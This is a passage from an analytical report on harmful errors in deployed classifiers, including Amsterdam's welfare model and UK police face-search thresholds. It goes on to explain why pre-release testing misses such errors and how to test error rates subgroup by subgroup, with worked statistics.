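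The excess of flags has a plausible explanation in the threshold. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in ordinary use. As an illustration, suppose the classes were equally common in training and 7% of real applications are worth investigating. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds for a score of 0.56 by the change in the odds of the class:

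$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 correspond to a probability of about 9%. An application right at the cut-off would look more likely than not to contain a serious problem, but ten out of eleven such applications would be fine. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to match what 0.56 meant in training.

A threshold of 9% makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating a sound one. The city's stated aims imply the opposite priority. Nobody seems to have chosen this ratio, which resulted from a training set that contained many suspicious cases.

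The calculation is rough because the 7% is the share of applications that staff flagged, and nobody measured how many deserved investigation. If the true figure were 3%, the share that the welfare recipients' council gave for fraud, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 4% chance that an application deserved investigation. The correction also assumes that problem applications look the same in both sets of data, although the training cases came from people already selected for investigation. Lighthouse Reports reaches the same broad conclusion from the pilot's results, which contained many more wrongful flags relative to missed cases, and considers a higher threshold an easy fix.

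The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain. The weights are an obvious possible cause of the reversal by nationality, because they lowered scores for non-Western applicants and raised them for Western applicants. If the 2023 applicants differed from those in the training data, a correction that was right for the training data could have been too strong for them. But the bias between men and women also reversed, and the city never reweighted by sex. The weights could have caused that indirectly, as they apparently did for parents. A change in who applied, or in how investigators judged the flagged cases, could also have caused it.

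The reversal for sex might also be partly chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women. A gap at least that large would appear about once in seven pilots even if the model treated the sexes alike. If there were more wrongful flags but the same 22% gap, chance would be a less likely explanation.

The records therefore show that fairness on the test data did not carry over to new applicants, but not that reweighting caused the new bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have helped separate the causes. The city instead returned to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a decision. Groot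 Wassink thought he could not have justified continuing a program that had shown so much bias.

### The threshold for British police face searches

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month. The software scores how similar each stored face is to the suspect's and returns a list of candidates above a threshold. Officers then look through the list.

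The government commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes the test. The laboratory searched about 180,000 custody photos for 401 volunteers, using pictures of them taken in 2022 for a test of another company's software. In some searches, the volunteer's own photo was among the custody photos, and the software should have found it. In the others, any candidate the software returned was a false positive. The table gives the false positive rate for each group of volunteers.

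| Threshold | True matches found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The row for 0.80 attracted the most attention because the rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the 0.04% is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if all the false matches for white volunteers came from one person. The difference between the groups is still far too large to be due to chance. Lower down the table, the ratio shrinks while the gap in percentage points grows, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people the software affects.

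The person at risk is someone in the database whose face resembles the one in the suspect's picture, usually, though not always, a person of the same race and sex. The risk to each group therefore depends on whose pictures police search with. The laboratory recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches followed national arrest figures. Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates, despite being only about 1% of those arrested, while White men would make up 29%, despite being 69% of those arrested. If the searches were spread evenly over the six groups of race and sex, Black women's share would be 37%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the searches can affect fairness more than the bias in the software.

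### Why the police reversed the change

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister, Jones (2026), said that the Home office, the interior ministry, received draft findings of possible bias in police facial recognition in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the problem that September. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

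The forces argued that "a once effective tactic" had become nearly useless, and they had a reasonable case. If trained staff examine every candidate and throw out the wrong ones, a false positive wastes a few minutes, while a missed match could leave a rapist free, so a low threshold is the right choice. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) relies on the same safeguard, stating that officers treat results as intelligence and must look for other evidence before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

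Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed London's use of the technology, replied that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights. Wrong matches also waste police time. The trade site DIGIT reported that the police and crime commissioners, elected officials who oversee the forces, found no proof of harm in any individual case but attributed that to luck rather than design. The ICO, the data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

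The fall from 56% to 14% means that 42 of every 100 searches stopped producing a candidate. Some of those searches would have led police to the culprit, and others would have produced only innocent people. The published figures don't show how many there were of each, so they aren't enough to determine who was right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost only about 7% of the true matches. But the volunteers' photos were in focus and generally of good quality, while pictures from street cameras are often blurred, and the laboratory notes that scores can change with image quality. The police could have measured the loss of true matches by rerunning solved cases at both settings.

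The same test suggests a threshold of 0.85 as a compromise. At that threshold, the false positive rate for Black women was 1.2% instead of 9.9%, and the software still found 97.4% of the true matches. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. The Home Office has said that the police threshold finds the true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software did that only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the police threshold is probably no stricter than the one with the 9.9% rate.

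### How far the threshold is to blame

Black women had the highest false positive rate at every threshold that produced any false positives, so the threshold did not create the difference between groups. The software is worse at telling some faces apart, and the threshold determines how many of the resulting false matches reach an officer. The reason could be that Cognitec's training data had too few dark-skinned faces, but nobody outside the company can check this from the published test.

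Old software is a better-documented explanation. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the version tested came out in 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In a similar test by the same laboratory, the Idemia software found every true match and produced no false positives for any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. With software that accurate, police would hardly have to choose between leads and fairness, at least on clear photos. But new software can still make far more errors for some groups than for others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison tools,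 cites a finding about the best-performing system of March 2025. For every false match among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, it produced 358 among West African women over 65. Those groups are at opposite extremes, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical search.

The institution bears more of the responsibility here than in the other three cases. Police chiefs knew about the bias, adopted a setting that reduced it and then abandoned that setting because of its drawbacks for them. The training code would not reveal that decision. In 2025 the police inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

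By late 2026 the same inspectorate had become more critical. In March, Jones told Parliament that it would examine whether the searches had led to wrongful arrests, and its report came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage, reports that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

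These findings weaken the main argument for the low threshold, because a false positive does little harm only when somebody catches it. They don't show how often the checks fail. According to CaraComp, the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the brief change, but the two figures may not cover the same searches. Forces also did not always record their use of the tool, so a person who became a suspect through a false match might never find out why.

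In August, the data regulator pressed police forces to follow its recommendations on facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), published on 4 November, announced government plans for a law on police use of the technology and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their thresholds and the corresponding error rates.

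## Why tests before release miss these errors

Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair on its test data but proved biased in its pilot. Google had presumably tested its photo labeller too. Developers nearly always test a classifier before they release it, so a harmful error that appears afterwards is usually one that the tests missed. This can happen in several ways, and better testing would prevent only some of them.

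### Testing with the training average

Developers usually test a finished classifier by calculating its average error on a random set of examples kept out of training. As D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, this test supports conclusions only about average performance on more data of the same kind.

A test that scores a classifier the same way training did repeats any mistake in the objective. If the training loss treated labelling a person "gorilla" like any other error, the test's error rate does too. A group too small to change the training average much usually has little effect on the test average. The test also misses a wrong target. Comparing the hospital program's cost predictions with actual costs would not have shown that the program overlooked illness.

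Public records suggest that medical software often comes with only average performance figures. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the summaries of 903 products authorised by the FDA, the US medical regulator. Only 505 summaries reported a clinical performance study. Of those, 28.7% gave information on men and women separately, and 23.2% did so for age groups. The companies may have measured more than they published, but a hospital choosing a product can't see unpublished results.

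### Rare errors and millions of photos

Suppose a labeller makes a certain error on a share p of photos. The chance that n randomly chosen test photos contain no such error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 test photos could still have a true error rate of 0.1%, according to the statistical rule of three. That rate would mean 10,000 errors in 10 million photos.

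| Test photos, none with the error | Highest plausible rate | Errors in 10 million photos at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But for an error as offensive as the one in Google Photos, even the ten errors in the last row would be too many. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, called such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack" when speaking to The New York Times.

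The limit is much looser for a small group. If 60 of the 3,000 test photos show Black people, finding no errors in those 60 is compatible with an error rate as high as 5%. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that it also works for subgroups, such as those defined by age or sex.

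The rule also assumes that the photos are independent, but errors can cluster, as Alciné's concert photos show. If a test set contains 3,000 photos of only 100 people, and the error depends mostly on the person, the limit is closer to 3% of people than to 0.1%. A tester could find the error with far fewer pictures by collecting dim photos of dark-skinned people, but would first have to suspect that such photos might cause it.

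### Subtypes inside a class

One label can cover several quite different conditions, so a classifier can have a low error rate for the whole class but a high one for a rare subtype. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a program that finds hip fractures on X-rays. It scored 0.994 out of 1 for ranking fractured hips above healthy ones. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by type.

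| Fractures | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 1.9% |
| Pertrochanteric, the commonest type | 319 | 0.3% |
| Cervical, through the neck of the thigh bone | 81 | 8.9% |
| Subtle, at any location | 38 | 10.0% |

Cervical fractures were 13% of the total, but they account for about seven of the twelve or so fractures that the program missed.

A second, more dangerous case involved a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall ranking score was 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The score was 0.94 for X-rays that showed a drain and 0.77 for those that didn't. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill,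 but neither the training label nor the test distinguished it from a treated one.

Rare subtypes aren't always hard to detect. In X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a third program did best on images with metal hardware in the bone, which were only 11% of the abnormal images. It did worst on worn joints, where Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought a miss would rarely matter.

Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, checked how general the problem is. They merged the many classes in public datasets into two, so that they knew every subtype, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. They then measured balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally. Across one large collection of datasets, this overall score had a correlation of 0.985 with the score on the rarer class's largest subtype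 and 0.789 with the score on its smallest.

One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the common class. The rare class has two subtypes. The classifier is right on 95% of the larger subtype, which makes up 90% of the rare class, and on 10% of the smaller one. Its accuracy on the rare class is then 86.5% and its balanced accuracy is about 91%, which most teams would accept. If the two subtypes were weighted equally within the rare class, balanced accuracy would be about 74%.

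A correlation of 0.789 is still high, so in these datasets a good overall score usually went with a good score on the smallest subtype. Maxson and colleagues also found cases where giving small subtypes more weight raised the overall score, because those subtypes were easier to classify. A team can make this correction only if it knows the subtypes, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that the groups a program fails on don't always match the information developers have about patients.

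### Classifiers with equal scores

Even a large test set can fail to show which of several very different classifiers a company is about to release. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many classifiers with equally good test scores. They trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photos of the retina. The copies had the same design and training photos, and differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training.

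The training photos came from four types of camera. On the standard test of 3,712 photos, the ten copies had similar scores. On 287 photos from a fifth type of camera, their scores varied more, and a difference in variation this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Two copies' risk estimates were about equally well calibrated on the first four cameras but differed markedly in calibration on the fifth, and a clinic with the fifth camera could have received either copy.

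The same experiment with a program for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The copies' accuracy varied more on particular skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. Chance was a less likely explanation for one medium-brown skin type, which had 798 photos. One of the darker types had only 109 photos, too few for a reliable conclusion.

The clearest result concerns stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All the copies did well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. The researchers then had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many other occupations. In some copies, the gap between the two similarity scores closely followed the share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of about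 0.7. In others, the correlation was only 0.3.

A copy's test score had little relation to how strongly it relied on gender (a correlation of 0.21), so accuracy did not require the stereotype. The developers could have trained several copies and kept the one that relied on gender least, but only if they had tested for that reliance.

Underspecification makes blame harder to assign. The 100 copies were trained with the same loss, so the loss can't explain why one was more stereotyped than another. But because that loss measured only average error, how stereotyped each copy became depended on chance. Adding a penalty for relying on gender might have prevented this.

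### Changes between the test and the clinic

After release, a classifier may meet different people, different equipment and a different base rate. The effect of the base rate is the easiest to calculate. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated Google's eye-screening software in Indian clinics. For severe disease it had a false negative rate of 3.0% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. At those two rates, flags would be wrong this often:

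| Patients with severe disease | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 4% |
| 3.7%, as in the clinics | 49% |
| 0.5% | 88% |

A developer who had tested the software on equal numbers of sick and healthy eyes could have advertised that its flags were 96% reliable, but the same software's flags were only about 51% reliable in the clinics.

Equipment matters because a classifier can learn features of a particular machine or hospital. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector by Zech and colleagues that did well in its own tests but much worse at some other hospitals. It had learned to use signs of where the X-ray came from.

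The people a classifier is used on after release may differ in ways that a cleaned-up test set leaves out. The eye-screening software could not read the photos of 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger ones. Testers who discard blurred photos before testing would miss this difference. The software refers patients with unreadable photos to a clinic, so older people get more unnecessary trips rather than more missed disease.

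Kopanitsa compared four systems before and after release at one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds in that time. The table gives their ranking scores and their calibration intercepts, which are negative when the predicted risks are too high.

| What the system predicts | Ranking: before release | Ranking: first 6 months | Ranking: later | Intercept: before release | Intercept: first 6 months | Intercept: later |
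|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on a ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.41 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.19 |

In the first six months, the first two systems' ranking barely changed, but their predicted risks were already too high. If the intercept has its usual meaning, those systems later overstated the odds by 40–50%. A hospital using a threshold chosen before release would then have raised more alarms than it intended.

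The decline had little connection with changes in the patients' age and sex. It was much more closely associated with missing and late data, for instance when nurses had not yet entered a patient's latest vital signs. This association in four anonymous systems doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that developers who test on complete historical records are using better data than the classifier will get after release.

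### When badly served users leave

Some errors don't exist yet when developers run their tests. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a loop in which a product serves one group slightly worse, some of that group leave, and the next version learns from fewer of them. In their basic model, users leave in proportion to the errors they experience:

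$$n_{t+1}=n_t\,(1-e_t)+b$$

Here n_t is the number of users a group has in round t, e_t is the group's error rate, and b is the number of new users who join each round. If the error rate stays at e, the group levels off at b/e users, so doubling the error rate halves the group's eventual size.

Suppose groups A and B each gain 1,000 new users a round, and the product makes errors on 10% of both. Each group then stays at 10,000. A retrained version happens to do slightly better on A and slightly worse on B. With invented error rates, the loop could go like this:

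| | Errors on A | Errors on B | Users in A afterwards | Users in B afterwards | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Round 1 | 9% | 11% | 10,100 | 9,900 | 49.5% |
| Round 2 | 8% | 13% | 10,292 | 9,613 | 48% |
| Eventually | 5% | 25% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 17% |

At each step, training on the average favours A a little more because A supplies more of the data, even if nobody neglected B at the start.

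Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a case like this. One classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. Accuracy was high for both groups at first, so a test of the first version would have correctly found no gap. In most runs, one group's accuracy then collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining. When the researchers instead trained only on examples with a high loss, giving more weight to those with the highest loss, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

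The researchers also paid online workers to copy out tweets in either African-American English or standard American English using autocomplete software, then say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate many rounds. For African-American English, ordinary training kept 70% of users and the alternative kept 85%. Because the workers only stated what they would do and the repeated rounds were simulated, this is evidence that the loop is plausible, but it does not show the loop happening in a real product.

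The loop also requires that people can leave. A user can delete a photo app, but a welfare applicant can't choose another city's model, and a person in a police database can't opt out.

### Errors that nobody records

Institutions often find out whether a classifier was right only for the people it flags. Suppose a hospital uses one to screen 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. The classifier flags 400 patients, and doctors examine them and find that 300 are ill and 100 are not. The other 200 ill patients are sent home, and unless they come back, the hospital's records won't show that the classifier missed 40% of the cases. If the hospital then retrains the classifier only on patients whom doctors examined, the training data will leave out the ill patients it missed.

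*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that British hospitals could face this problem if they let software clear X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals now find mistakes partly by auditing discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and they would lose that check for X-rays no radiologist had read. The article suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software classified as normal. Complaints may not be enough, according to the article, because users of medical devices rarely report faults.

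The true answer can also arrive late or depend on the classifier. In Kopanitsa's four systems, outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to reach the records. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the records may count the alert as a false alarm.

Brant and colleagues avoided most of these problems. About once a quarter, they drew a random sample from everyone the eye-screening software had assessed, flagged or not, and eye specialists graded the photos. The software had sent all 146 patients with severe disease to a clinic, although it had rated four of them as less ill than they were. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2%. The researchers estimated that about 22,200 of the 600,000 people screened had severe disease, so the software could still have missed about 450 of them. The sample also left out photos on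 which the specialists couldn't agree, which may have been the hardest ones.

### How often errors appear only after release

The best-known harmful errors surfaced after release, but they are a poor guide to how often testing misses such errors. Suppose companies make 100 harmful errors, catch 95 in testing and release products with the other five. If they publish nothing about the 95, the public will hear only about errors that testing missed. A rare exception is an error in Google's Nest camera, which was caught inside the company and became public through one anonymous source.

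The errors that become public after release are also a biased sample. Someone who receives an insulting label can post a screenshot, as Alciné did, but a patient whom a program wrongly sends home may never learn that a program was involved.

Recalls of medical products give a better count, because researchers know how many products there are. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI products authorised in the US had been recalled at least once. Of their 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of authorisation.

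*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 2.6% for products with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. Much of this gap may come from other differences between the products. After adjusting for those, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical product with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a study and 4.9% if it didn't, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

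Recalls are also an imperfect measure of classifier errors. The most common problem Ren and colleagues found among recalled products was that people had used them in unintended ways. If a product fails mainly on one small group, the manufacturer may never notice enough complaints to recall it.

Studies that follow classifiers over time have had different results. All four systems in Kopanitsa's study got worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance deteriorated in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this isn't an estimate for medical products. In Brant's study, Google's eye-screening software performed about as well after roughly 600,000 patients as it had in earlier studies. Several of Brant's co-authors work for Google, and companies whose products had failed would be less eager to publish.

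Testing before release can work when the conditions resemble real use. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a trial of several eye-screening programs in India's public health system. False negative rates ranged from 2% to 40%, and false positive rates from 4% to 86%. Any clinic would have noticed the worst of these within days, but the trial found them before any of the programs went into service in that system.

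Harmful errors probably often appear only after release, because so many mechanisms let them through testing. But nobody has measured how often. The main results of the before-and-after studies by Kopanitsa and by Brant and colleagues don't give missed cases by sex or ethnic group, so they can't show whether a gap between groups opened after release. To measure the proportion of harmful errors that testing misses, researchers would need companies to publish the ones they caught in testing as well as the ones they missed.

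## Testing error rates subgroup by subgroup

Subgroup testing measures a classifier's error rate separately for each group, which can reveal errors that don't show up in the average. With two large groups, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder when the groups are small or number in the thousands, and harder still when nobody has thought of the group on which the classifier fails.

### The steps of a test

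Testers first choose the groups and an error rate that matches the harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) work through the choice for several hospital programs in *KAISEN*. When a program that monitors patients for sepsis misses a case, the patient may die for lack of antibiotics, whereas a false alarm mostly takes up staff time and attention. They would therefore compare the share of cases missed in each group at a fixed alarm rate. False positives do more damage in a program that predicts deaths in intensive care, because a doctor might raise end-of-life care with a family too early.

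Testers then estimate each group's error rate with a confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well. They compare the gap between groups with a limit they set beforehand, because a team that sets the limit afterwards can pick one its product meets. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the measured gap is 4, with an interval from 1 to 7. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes values above and below the limit, so the testers need more data.

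Many audits leave out the interval. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed limit on the measured gap treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They propose testing whether chance could explain the gap. Used alone, this test can flag gaps too small to matter. With a million people in each group, a difference between error rates of 10.0% and 10.1% is statistically significant. Comparing the interval with a limit avoids both problems.

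### Gender Shades

The best-known subgroup test is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in one set), so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and they grouped the six grades into lighter and darker. They classified people by skin type rather than race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin tone and racial categories differ between countries.

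| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

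The totals are consistent only if these figures are the share of each group that the product got wrong. The original table instead describes them as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them false discovery rates.

Separate tests by sex and by skin type would have found gaps but understated the worst one. Microsoft's product had an error rate of 0% for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The last figure would have been 7.7% if the two disadvantages had added up.

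The test set had 271 darker-skinned women, so the interval around the 20.8% error rate runs from about 16% to 26%. The classifier made no errors on the 385 lighter-skinned men, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.8%, so chance can't explain the difference between the two groups.

Image quality might have explained the difference in error rates between subgroups, because the Nordic portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were of consistent quality and the politicians had a wide range of skin types. All of the errors Microsoft's classifier made there were on darker-skinned women. This is good evidence that image quality isn't the whole explanation, although the South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Finding no errors among 27 people is compatible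 with a true error rate of about 10%.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them two months later. By August 2018 all three had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. IBM reported 3.5% from its own version of the test, which counted only labels given with more than 99% confidence. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. Publicly naming the companies seems to have led them to improve their products, but nobody had measured earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's products, which may also have been improving without being named.

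Even with a smaller gap, it was still unclear whether companies should sell such a product. Microsoft stopped offering gender detection to new customers in June 2022, citing risks such as stereotyping and discrimination. The Gender Shades test also had only two gender labels, which annotators assigned from names, titles and appearance. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a later audit in which commercial products did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all.

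Researchers still haven't settled which groups to compare when testing face recognition in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the software has become much more accurate but that gaps between groups persist. It asks whether testers should compare people by race or by skin tone, since faces differ in shape as well as skin tone. Most studies use a few broad categories, so it isn't known whether accuracy differs between, for example, Vietnamese and Korean people.

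### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the true false positive rates are p₁ in one group and p₂ in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many cases:

$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
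| 1% and 20% | about 40 |

Gaps as large as those in Gender Shades show up in small samples, but telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes thousands of cases. Only people who have a disease count towards a classifier's false negative rate for it, so if 5% of people have the disease, finding 2,300 people with it takes a sample of 46,000 in each group.

Combining several attributes makes groups shrink quickly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospital records. Four racial categories, four age bands and two sexes made 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members. The test set included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. At that rate, a test set with 2,300 Hispanic women over 80 would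 need about 1.9 million patients.

Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If a classifier treats 32 groups identically and testers run an independent check on each one at the 5% level, there is an 81% chance that at least one group will look significantly worse or better. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 32, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed per group, from 2,300 to 4,700.

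Some groups are too small for a test to detect any gap. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier refuses 90% of all applicants, their test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is refused. At that 90% rate, the chance of 35 refusals in a row is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment with the same planted gap in groups of different sizes. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had only 5 people and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such small groups unresolved rather than fair. It suggests that auditors then look at other evidence, such as which facts about a person the classifier uses and how the organisation makes decisions.

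### Pooling related groups

Six Hispanic women over 80 are too few for a useful error rate, but the test set contains many other Hispanic patients, women and people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues use them to improve the estimate. They first calculate the error rate Z_a in each group a. Then they describe each group by a list of features φ_a, which includes its race, sex and age band, a marker for that exact combination, and averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits. Finally, they fit a regression that predicts the error rates from the features by minimising

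$$\sum_a\frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The first term penalises estimates that are far from the measured rates. It gives larger groups more weight because n_a is the group's size, and σ² measures how much results vary from person to person. The second term penalises each feature the model uses. With λ = 0 the method returns the measured rates, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

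Suppose a classifier wrongly flags three of the six Hispanic women over 80, a raw rate of 50%. If the overall rate is 18%, and the regression adds 6 points for patients over 80 and 2 points for Hispanic patients, the pooled estimate for these women is about 26%. The estimate moves towards 50% only if the data justify a separate term for this combination of traits.

In tests on the diabetes data, pooling made the estimates for small groups far more accurate and narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20% without making them less reliable. Simpler methods that pull every group's rate towards the average were about as accurate, but there was no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them. The regression detected differences between groups in false positive rates but not in false negative rates. Herlihy and colleagues attribute the lack of a detected difference in false negative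 rates to too little data and do not take it as evidence of equal treatment.

Pooling works worst on the pattern that Gender Shades found. It assumes that a combination of attributes adds no harm of its own until the data show otherwise. If the test set had included only a handful of darker-skinned women, pooling would probably have put Microsoft's error rate for them near the 7.7% that the other groups' rates imply.

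### Searching many overlapping groups

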